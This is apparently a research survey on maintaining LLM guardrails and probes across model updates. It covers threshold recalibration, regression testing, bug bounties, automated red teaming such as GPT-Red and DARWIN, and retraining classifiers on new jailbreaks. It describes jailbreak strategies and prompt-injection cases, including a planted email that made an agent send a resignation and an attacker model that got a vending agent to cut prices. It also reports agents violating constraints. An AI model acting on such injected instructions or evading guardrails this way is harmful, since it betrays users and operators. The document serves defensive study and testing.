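| Change in every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
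|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier example where every score rose by 20 points. The first row is close to what happened with the Mistral chat model.

A change in spread also affects the false-positive rate. If the harmless mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows by 20%, the rate rises from 1% to 2.6%.

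Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to a model change. The same upward shift of 1 multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by about 5, a 1% rate by 9 and a 0.1% rate by 18. In Shire and Kim's tests, 11 of the 18 cases failed with a 1% target and 6 with a 5% target. Operators of large services need very low false-positive rates, so they have the most reason to check their thresholds when the model changes.

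For the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the model before scoring any results. The model's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 tests across several layers. Many of those tests were easy to predict because the rate barely moved. Among the 22 tests where it did move, the model was within that factor in 17, compared with 9 for a version that ignored the change in spread. The model needs scores from after the update, so it can only explain a change once it has happened.

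### Choosing a health check

An operator can turn the same idea into a check that needs no new labels. It keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold and runs them through the new model. It then compares the false-positive rates that two normal distributions would give:

G = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁) / σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀) / σ₀)

Z is a standard normal variable, and the check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose a bank's harmless scores had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15 under the old model. With the threshold at 55, the estimated false-positive rate was 1%. If the new model gives a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 16, the estimate rises to 5.2%, so G is about 5.3 and the check raises an alarm.

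Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 first-phase tests, with probes at many layers. About 103 of the probes had failed by their definition. The AUROC check in the table raises an alarm if AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or falls below 0.70, criteria they took from Duan.

| Check | Failed probes it caught | Sound probes it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
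| Direct count of flagged harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to a change anywhere in the score distribution, including changes far below the threshold that do not affect what the guardrail blocks. It therefore raised an alarm for almost half of the sound probes.

The direct count is the simplest check, but it needs plenty of prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number n required to measure a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value:

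n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

An operator needs about 1,600 harmless prompts to measure a 1% rate to within half its value, and 40,000 to measure it to within a tenth. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 63% of the rate. Measuring a 0.05% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 128,000 prompts.

Comparing the two models' internals can't replace retesting the probe on the new model. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, one common similarity measure, for which 1 means a perfect match, was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. A probe can also keep working when the internals change noticeably. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees in models retrained by distillation (learning from another model's outputs),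 but the old probes' AUROC changed by only about 0.01.

An operator should still check AUROC, because some updates damage the ranking. Duan froze probes for four safety tasks on two open models and then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to reduce computation, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of tests. Probes for personal information degraded most, partly because two of the fine-tuning methods changed how the model handled such information. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes on a small Qwen model also lost 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC after fine-tuning that taught the model to refuse.

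Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models lost much less, typically about 0.009 compared with Duan's 0.037. The studies used different models, data and tasks, and nobody has yet worked out which of these differences explains the gap.

### A broken guardrail can stay confident

A guardrail can fail without becoming much less confident. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of a balanced sample of online comments. They kept the classifier fixed and added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings to imitate model updates. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. In 72% of its errors, it was more than 80% confident.

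This kind of classifier computes confidence from the distance between an embedding and the boundary that separates toxic from harmless content. Noise can push an embedding far onto the wrong side of the boundary, so the classifier gets it wrong with as much confidence as before. An operator who monitors average confidence could miss the failure.

The study is weaker evidence about how often real updates cause such a collapse. Sahoo and colleagues say the failure begins at noise equivalent to a rotation of about one degree. But by their formula, noise of that strength in each of 896 coordinates is about 0.6 times as long as the embedding and rotates it by about 30 degrees. They also report a collapse when they moved every embedding by the same small vector, although that should add nearly the same amount to every score and leave AUROC almost unchanged.

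They also conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. However, their base model had 0.6 billion parameters and their tuned model had 4 billion, so size could explain the difference. Shire and Kim compared base and tuned versions of the same models, retraining the probe on each, and found slightly better separation in the tuned versions.

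### Setting the threshold again

If the update has preserved the probe's ranking of prompts, the repair is simple. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine of Shire and Kim's first-phase cases. The repair does not always restore detection, however. In the case where the false-positive rate had risen most, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

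The operator has to keep the text of the prompts, because the old scores do not apply to the new model. The operator also needs the new model's hidden states. A bank that rents a model usually cannot see these, so the supplier has to make the repair. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic, including any new languages.

Recent live traffic is a risky replacement for a stored set because it contains an unknown share of attacks. Shire and Kim tried a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among traffic scores, so the guardrail keeps flagging the same share of requests. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold to hold the flagged share constant, and the guardrail caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

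Attackers could also tamper with the stored set. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-positive target, about ten prompts score above the threshold. If ten harmful prompts with very high scores get into the set, they become those ten, and the new threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the guardrail then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. The false-positive rate measured on the same contaminated set would still be 1%. Operators should therefore restrict who can edit the set, record changes, and test every new threshold on labelled harmful prompts stored separately.

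Those harmful prompts also help when the update is malicious. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. In one of the three categories they tried, three of five updates passed both the AUROC rule and the estimated-rate check. A private set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three of those updates. However, Shire and Kim designed that test after seeing the attack and did not try an attacker who knew about it.

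Many operators use several thresholds, perhaps blocking the highest scores and sending middling ones to a reviewer. Berlin's method corrects them all at once by converting raw scores to a fixed scale, where a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. After each update, the operator recalculates the conversion from harmless examples, and the rules that use the scores don't need to change. In a test on credit-card fraud data, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets, for targets down to 0.1%. Berlin has not reported a test on a language-model guardrail.

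A new threshold cannot repair a broken ranking. Duan used *realignment*, which runs unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged probes by Duan's AUROC standard. However, Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate after realignment was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map and in 13 of 27 with another, so operators should measure it again after realigning a probe.

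### What to test at every model change

A model update can break other controls besides the guardrail. Operators can look for these failures with a *regression suite*, a fixed set of test cases that they rerun after each change to check that what worked before still works. In *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), the suite also runs after changes to prompt templates, search ranking or the documents the system draws on.

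Suppliers sometimes change a hosted model without changing its name, so the suite should run on a schedule too. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point to faults at Anthropic in 2025 that misrouted up to 16% of one Claude model's requests with no visible change for customers. They propose that each customer write down its own requirements, group the tests by risk, and refuse an update if any group falls below its limit, so that a good overall average cannot hide a failure in one group. They tried this by hand on only 25 prompts, and some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in the next, so each case needs several runs.

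Operators have to run the cases because they cannot reliably predict which ones will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It tests warning signs that are easy to compute, such as low confidence or a large change in the output, and finds none that works in every setting.

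*RADE* (2026) defines a simple measure of what has changed, the share of requests for which the old version gₜ and the new version gₜ₊₁ choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or asking a person:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Suppose the bank's suite has 1,000 requests and each version blocks 60. If the new version passes 30 requests that the old one blocked and blocks 30 that the old one passed, the totals match but D is 6%. Someone should read the 60 requests whose results changed, since some of the changes may be improvements.

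The guardrail tests measure the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use. They need ordinary harmless requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and labelled harmful requests from each category.

Refusals need their own test. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. Raters gave refusals the lowest harm rating, so a model could improve its harm score by refusing more. The bank should count refusals of legitimate requests separately from refusals of forbidden ones.

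For an assistant that can act, the suite should also check which tools the new model tries to use. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer models committed violations less often in five families and more often in four, and the rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. Forty scenarios are enough to show changes this large, but if a bank ran 40 scenarios once and saw no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

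A new model may also write its tool calls differently. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for research groups. When the system was switched to a model from another family, the surrounding software added stray markers to about 3% of the tool names in the prompt, and the model then produced calls with malformed arguments. The bank should confirm that its access rule still blocks a request for another customer's account and that it rejects any call it cannot parse. Once the tests pass, the bank should record the model, threshold and policy versions together, so that nobody later combines a new model with an old threshold.

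The last group of tests replays known attacks. They show whether an old weakness has come back, but a new model can have different weaknesses. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), researchers used an automated search to attack four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the successful attacks on one generation also worked on another. Replaying attacks from Gemma 2 would have made Gemma 3 look much safer than it was, so a new model also needs its own search for attacks.

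## Finding new attacks: monitoring, bounties and automated red teaming

Operators look for attacks missing from their stored tests by monitoring their own traffic, taking reports from paid and unpaid outsiders, and, increasingly, running automated attackers.

### Attacks that other people find

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company looks for ways around its filters for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's main concern is a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a model to give detailed answers to most questions in one of these fields. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon.

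A guardrail on live traffic has to run fast enough that users don't notice a delay. Anthropic's offline classifiers review traffic without that limit, so they can be larger and slower and may detect a jailbreak that the guardrail missed. They can also catch attackers who would never report what they found. But they run after the model has answered, and an attack that gets past the guardrail may get past them too.

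Bug bounties find attacks that nobody has yet used for harm. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for methods that worked on more questions and drew better answers. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, which would make the top payment worth $520 an hour.

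A bounty reveals only what people choose to report to the developer, and the programme's rules limit what they look for. The 2025 bounty did not cover cyberattacks or methods that worked on only a single question. Anthropic opened a bounty for cyberattack jailbreaks in July 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), the company judges each report partly by how easy the method is to discover and turn into a tool, and by how many of the model's abilities it unlocks.

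Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys, especially keys belonging to organisations it has exempted from the filters. These searches reveal attacks that are spreading, but anyone else who reads the same forums can copy them. Attacks that stay within a small group may never appear there.

Customer reports come mostly from victims, so they arrive late. When one of the bank's customers complains about a payment the assistant should not have made, the money is already gone.

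Anthropic uses some of these sources to check others. It runs its offline classifiers on the bounty participants' traffic to see how well the classifiers spot people who get past the guardrail. If 20 participants got past it and the classifiers flagged 15, the classifiers would have missed a quarter. Real attackers might be harder to spot because they have more reason to hide. Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks on sale, since a black-market price above the bounty would mean the bounty pays too little.

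### From a report to a fix at Anthropic

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it considers whether the method is public, how many questions it works on and how good the answers are. It weighs these against the cost of each possible fix and the effect on legitimate users. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

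To respond to a reported jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write variations on it, which become training data for a new classifier. Building the classifier then takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but putting it into production can take days.

Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how quickly Anthropic responds. If each one worked for three days after publication, the forecast would hold only if new ones appeared at most once every 15 to 30 days. If each worked for ten days, they could appear at most once every 50 to 100 days. The forecast doesn't cover unpublished jailbreaks.

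Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still has sections on offline monitoring, the bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. The clearest later change is in red teaming. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of improving its internal red teaming by January 2027, because it might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could imitate. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties run from April to September, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. A comparison with bounty hunters is only weak evidence about the more sophisticated attackers who prompted the goal.

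The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges on them. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had said it tested its safeguards for consistency across products. Bounty hunters were unlikely to find the missing classifiers because they attack the systems the developer gives them.

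### OpenAI's Atlas loop

OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that reads web pages and emails and can click and type for the user, so it often handles text written by strangers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a loop for finding prompt injections against this agent and training it to ignore them.

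The loop starts with an attacker, a language model that OpenAI trains by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model when it succeeds. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and may repeat the process several times before submitting a final version.

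OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that still work. In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI sent a newly trained model to all Atlas users. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards. When it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add that to the loop too.

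Users cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has more information than an outsider would. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email the attacker had planted led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says some attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps. It did not publish the attacks' success rate before and after the update, or how long the update took to reach users after the discovery.

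### GPT-Red

In an earlier account of its red teaming, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that did not work. Its current attacker, GPT-Red, is much stronger. OpenAI trained it through *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defender models learn by competing (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as a web search. The attacker may usually change only one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a single search result. The attacker tests draft attacks on the defender, then submits one. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the attack and completes its task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow kind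 of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders.

Training GPT-Red used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. It keeps GPT-Red inside the company.

OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), describes a recreation of a 2025 contest in which human red teamers had tried to divert GPT-5.1 with hidden instructions. The GPT-Red attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Some of this advantage may come from its access to the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had one attempt and much better when it could test drafts.

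GPT-Red also succeeded against a live system, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws.

OpenAI measured GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection in several ways. In the table, direct injections are text a user types to override the developer's instructions, and the other rows cover instructions planted in content the model reads.

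| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and domains kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The human attacks are an easy test because people wrote them for older models. The last row is the hardest, partly because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. Newer models are still much more resistant. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review for *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that over 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

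Even at a 4% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues ran the contest test without OpenAI's other safeguards, so an attacker should succeed less often against the full product. These results fit what OpenAI wrote in its Atlas announcement, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI said there that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

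### Training a guardrail against a growing set of attacks

GPT-Red's attacks change the model itself, while *DARWIN*, from July 2026, trains a separate guardrail. Its attacker gathers strategies from public sources and generates variations on them. The attacker keeps a new strategy only if the strategy works on a test model and differs enough from those already collected. It also learns from each failed attempt which strategy to try next.

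The guardrail trains on the resulting prompts, and the attacker then looks for ways past the updated version. The training data also includes harmless requests disguised in the same ways, so that the guardrail does not learn to block every strangely worded message. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the guardrail allowed 80% when its training data included these disguised harmless examples and 59% when it did not.

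The guardrail trained in the loop caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. A guardrail trained on the same number of examples, drawn from a fixed set of the strongest attacker's attacks, caught 89.6%. The loop also helped against unfamiliar attacks. The success rate of attack families left out of training fell from 54% against an early guardrail to 26% against the latest one. When the attacker's collection stayed fixed at 50 strategies, the rate fell only to 49%.

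### Whether an internal attacker finds what outsiders find

To close a hole before anyone uses it, a developer has to find it before outsiders do. So finding the attacks that outsiders will find matters more than finding the most attacks. If a developer closes 1,000 holes in a month and outsiders find ten, four of which were not among the 1,000, attackers have four that work.

OpenAI's best evidence that automated red teaming finds new attacks is that its Atlas attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Someone, such as a criminal, could still have found the same strategies earlier and not reported them.

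After MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-Red had invented a new class of prompt injection, researchers with no connection to OpenAI said they had found a very similar attack at around the same time. Their attack was part of their winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs, and it has updated its paper to acknowledge their work. So an internal attacker can find what outsiders find, but its lead may be short, and OpenAI has to train and release a more resistant model before others use the attack.

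GPT-Red also has known weaknesses. It has had less training on attacks that take place over a long conversation, attacks that use images and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review notes that human attackers would have little trouble with back-and-forth conversation. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has missed. OpenAI therefore sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that people have found and uses it to generate all the variations.

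The DARWIN paper measured how much its attacker depended on outside ideas. With its full set of methods, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 78.2% of a standard set of harmful requests. When it could still invent strategies but could not collect new ones from public sources, its success rate fell to 52.0%.

Developers still pay people to find new attacks. In October 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a public prompt injection contest, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Gray Swan runs the contest and has a community of about 15,000 people. But its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the strongest models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer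 in the company's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks people without a technical background can still learn, and the company has added beginner challenges between the main competitions.

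## Turning a few observed attacks into an updated classifier

An operator that has just found a new attack usually has only a few examples of it. A guardrail trained on five prompts may learn to block those five and little else, so an attacker can get past it by rewording them. Waiting to collect more examples means letting more attacks through. Operators can instead have a language model write more examples, as Anthropic does.

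### Many variants from one attack

Peng and colleagues introduced this step in 2024 and called it *proliferation*. They showed a language model one successful jailbreak, had it summarise the technique, and asked it to write a new prompt that used the technique for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 such attempts for each technique. Proliferation produces close variants of an attack the operator already has, whereas automated red teaming searches for new attacks.

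Their benchmark covers six jailbreak strategies. In one, a second language model keeps refining a prompt until it works. Another hides the harmful request inside a writing or coding task, and a third asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. The other three fill a long prompt with examples of harmful answers, lead a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, or put the request into a cipher. For each strategy, Peng and colleagues also held out a variant, such as a different cipher, to imitate attackers who adapt after a fix.

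They compared five ways of using the examples:

| Method | What the operator does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts | Strong on the same strategies, much weaker on changed versions |
| Guardrail retraining | Trains the guardrail further on the attacks and on harmless prompts | Best on both |
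| Embedding classifier | Trains a small classifier on the prompts' embeddings | Much weaker on changed versions |
| Examples in the prompt | Shows the guardrail the five known attacks most similar to each incoming request | Lost less on changed versions than the pattern and embedding methods |
| Defence prompt | Adds a text, written by a language model, to the end of each user's message | Sometimes better on changed versions than on the originals |

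The tests placed Meta's Llama Guard 2 in front of three chat models and gave each method one example of each strategy. Retraining the guardrail cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for changed versions of them, the reductions of more than 240-fold and 15-fold mentioned earlier. If these reductions held for the hypothetical attack that gets through 50 times a day, it would get through about once every five days after the update, and a changed version about three times a day.

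Adding generated examples to the training data greatly reduced successful attacks. When the training data only repeated the one observed jailbreak, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and changed strategies. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the remaining successful attacks by about 40%, and not every stronger model did better.

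A guardrail could also stop more attacks by blocking more of everything. To rule this out, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after retraining so that the guardrail refused about as often as before, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on before. The retrained guardrail may therefore have fitted that collection in particular, and an operator with different traffic could see more false positives.

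In their benchmark, Peng and colleagues also assume that someone recognises a successful jailbreak afterwards and reports it. They warn that attackers who know how the update method works might design attacks around it, but they did not test this.

### Letting the guardrail label its own traffic

Proliferation requires someone to identify an attack first. Piet and colleagues tried to remove this requirement. Each week they ran their jailbreak detector on the new prompts, treated its verdicts as correct labels, added the prompts to the training set and retrained the detector. People had labelled only the first month of data.

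Over the ten-month dataset, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A version Piet and colleagues retrained every week on human labels did equally well, while one they never retrained caught 95.8%. The method worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed gradually. A detector that recognised most of one week's jailbreaks could use its own labels to learn the small changes that would matter the next week.

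Self-labelling worked less well when it started from one week of human labels instead of a month. The detector then caught 97.3% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for weekly human labelling. Detection also suffered when Piet and colleagues retrained only on the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least sure about. It caught 97.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the detector they had not retrained.

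Self-labelling fails when an attack is unlike anything in the training data, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that label. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of machine-generated attack that were missing from their dataset. The self-labelling detector caught 10% of the prompts that drew harmful answers for one kind and 14% for the other.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector based on what a prompt does. For each prompt that drew a harmful answer, it separates the harmful request from the surrounding text. It then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and counts the kinds of harm in the answers. If there are five or more, the text is probably a reusable jailbreak. This detector caught 51% of one new kind of jailbreak and 79% of the other. It was worse than the self-labelling detector on familiar jailbreaks and needs too much computation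 to run on every prompt. They suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain the classifier automatically.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses a similar signal without an analyst. When its input detector misses a jailbreak but its output detector catches the harmful answer, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for its database of known attacks. It also searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and imports them. An attack that gets past both detectors can't enter the database by the first route.

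### Learning a new attack without forgetting old ones

When a neural network trains on new data, its performance on earlier tasks can collapse, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A guardrail that learns to block prompts written in cipher might start letting through the role-play prompts it blocked last month. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes a trade-off in network security, where a model that preserves too much of its old behaviour can't learn new attack patterns and one that preserves too little forgets the old ones.

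In tests on image classifiers, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) found that training on only the newest attack usually made them quickly forget the previous one. The most common remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old attacks into the new training data. The paper points out that replay is always possible because a defender still knows how the old attacks work.

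Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to limit forgetting in *AdaptiveGuard* by making very small updates. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. They first tested Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts and three disguised versions of each. It caught 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three disguised sets.

AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier built on GPT-2, together with a detector for prompts that differ from its training data, or *out-of-distribution* prompts. The detector averages the classifier's internal numbers for a prompt x into one list, f(x), and measures how far that list lies from the centre of the safe training prompts and from the centre of the unsafe ones:

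d(x) = min over c of √( (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) )

Here μ_c is the centre of class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction. Dividing by the spread gives more weight to distance from the centre in directions where the training prompts vary little. A prompt that lies farther out than 99% of the training prompts triggers an update.

The detector recognised 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten techniques, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, so it must also have flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, or 3.5%. At 10 million requests a day, it would flag around 350,000 harmless or already familiar requests. Yang and colleagues trained only on the jailbreaks the detector had correctly recognised, so their results don't show what would happen if the false alarms entered the training data too.

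The updates used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Each update used a single prompt and took 0.6 seconds. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best detection rate on a new attack, while Llama Guard needed a median of 4. Prompts that were in Zulu or encoded took the longest to learn.

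To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues used the *F1 score*, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful requests caught, FP the number of harmless requests flagged and FN the number of harmful requests missed. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% on the 954 ordinary prompts, within 0.4 points of its earlier score, and the larger version of Llama Guard scored 80%. AdaptiveGuard also scored 80% when Yang and colleagues retrained all of its weights instead of using LoRA.

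These scores look better than they are, because 640 of the 954 prompts were harmful. By the formula above, a guardrail that flagged every prompt would also score 80%. The updates contained only attacks, which could push a model towards flagging everything, and the test on new attacks contained no harmless prompts, so it could not have revealed this.

Yang and colleagues also updated one model on all ten attacks in sequence, and it detected every held-out example of each. They tested detection of each attack just after the update for that attack, so the result gives little evidence of whether the model could still detect the first attack after learning the tenth.

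Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting more directly in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They trained single guardrails on five groups of threats in sequence, and the guardrails became worse at identifying the type of violation. Their alternative, RouteGuard, has a small classifier for each group and a router that selects which classifiers check each request. To add a new threat, the operator trains one new classifier and updates the router, leaving the other classifiers unchanged.

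RouteGuard kept more of its earlier performance than the single guardrails did. It still needs old data, because Mo and colleagues updated the router on a 20% sample from all the groups. The router can also introduce errors, since a request it sends to no classifier passes as safe. When the researchers trained everything at once, the best RouteGuard had an average F1 of 70.99 across threat categories, against 70.54 for the best single guardrail, so its main advantage is that it is easier to update.

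### Sangfor's production pipeline

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete published account of such a loop in commercial use. It describes Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a system from the Chinese security company Sangfor. Since April 2026, SESG has produced most updates to the company's guardrail, a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier. It looks for new jailbreak techniques and new categories of harmful content that the guardrail never learned.

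**Finding the gap.** Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal red teaming, research papers and online forums. New harm categories are harder to spot because the requests look ordinary. Ming and colleagues say that these gaps come to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that notices the guardrail letting through requests for help with gambling. As a backup, SESG gives each conversation x a novelty score, its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

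s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The sum is over those ten examples x′. φ(x) is the conversation's embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A conversation with an average similarity of 0.9 to its ten nearest examples scores 0.1, and one with an average of 0.5 scores 0.5.

SESG scores the training examples by comparing them with one another, then keeps new conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. Even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1% of it would pass this test, or 100,000 requests a day for the hypothetical assistant. SESG therefore groups similar conversations into clusters and shows a cluster to staff only when it has at least 30 members. If the new attack's 100 daily attempts all landed in one cluster, that cluster would reach 30 members in about seven hours. At two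 attempts a day, it would take 15 days.

Staff decide whether a cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. If they confirm a threat, they write a description to go with the examples and state what does and does not count as harmful. With gambling, for example, coaching someone on how to bet counts, but discussing how to prevent gambling does not.

Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, a model works out rewriting rules from the observed examples and applies them to stored, labeled requests. Some of those requests are harmless, as in DARWIN's training data.

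For a new category, all the harmless training examples are closely related to the forbidden subject. If the data contained only requests for betting advice and unrelated messages, the guardrail could do well in training by flagging every mention of gambling. It would then block a bank customer who asked how to stop payments to a casino. Another model checks each label against the boundary that staff wrote and sends mistakes back for correction.

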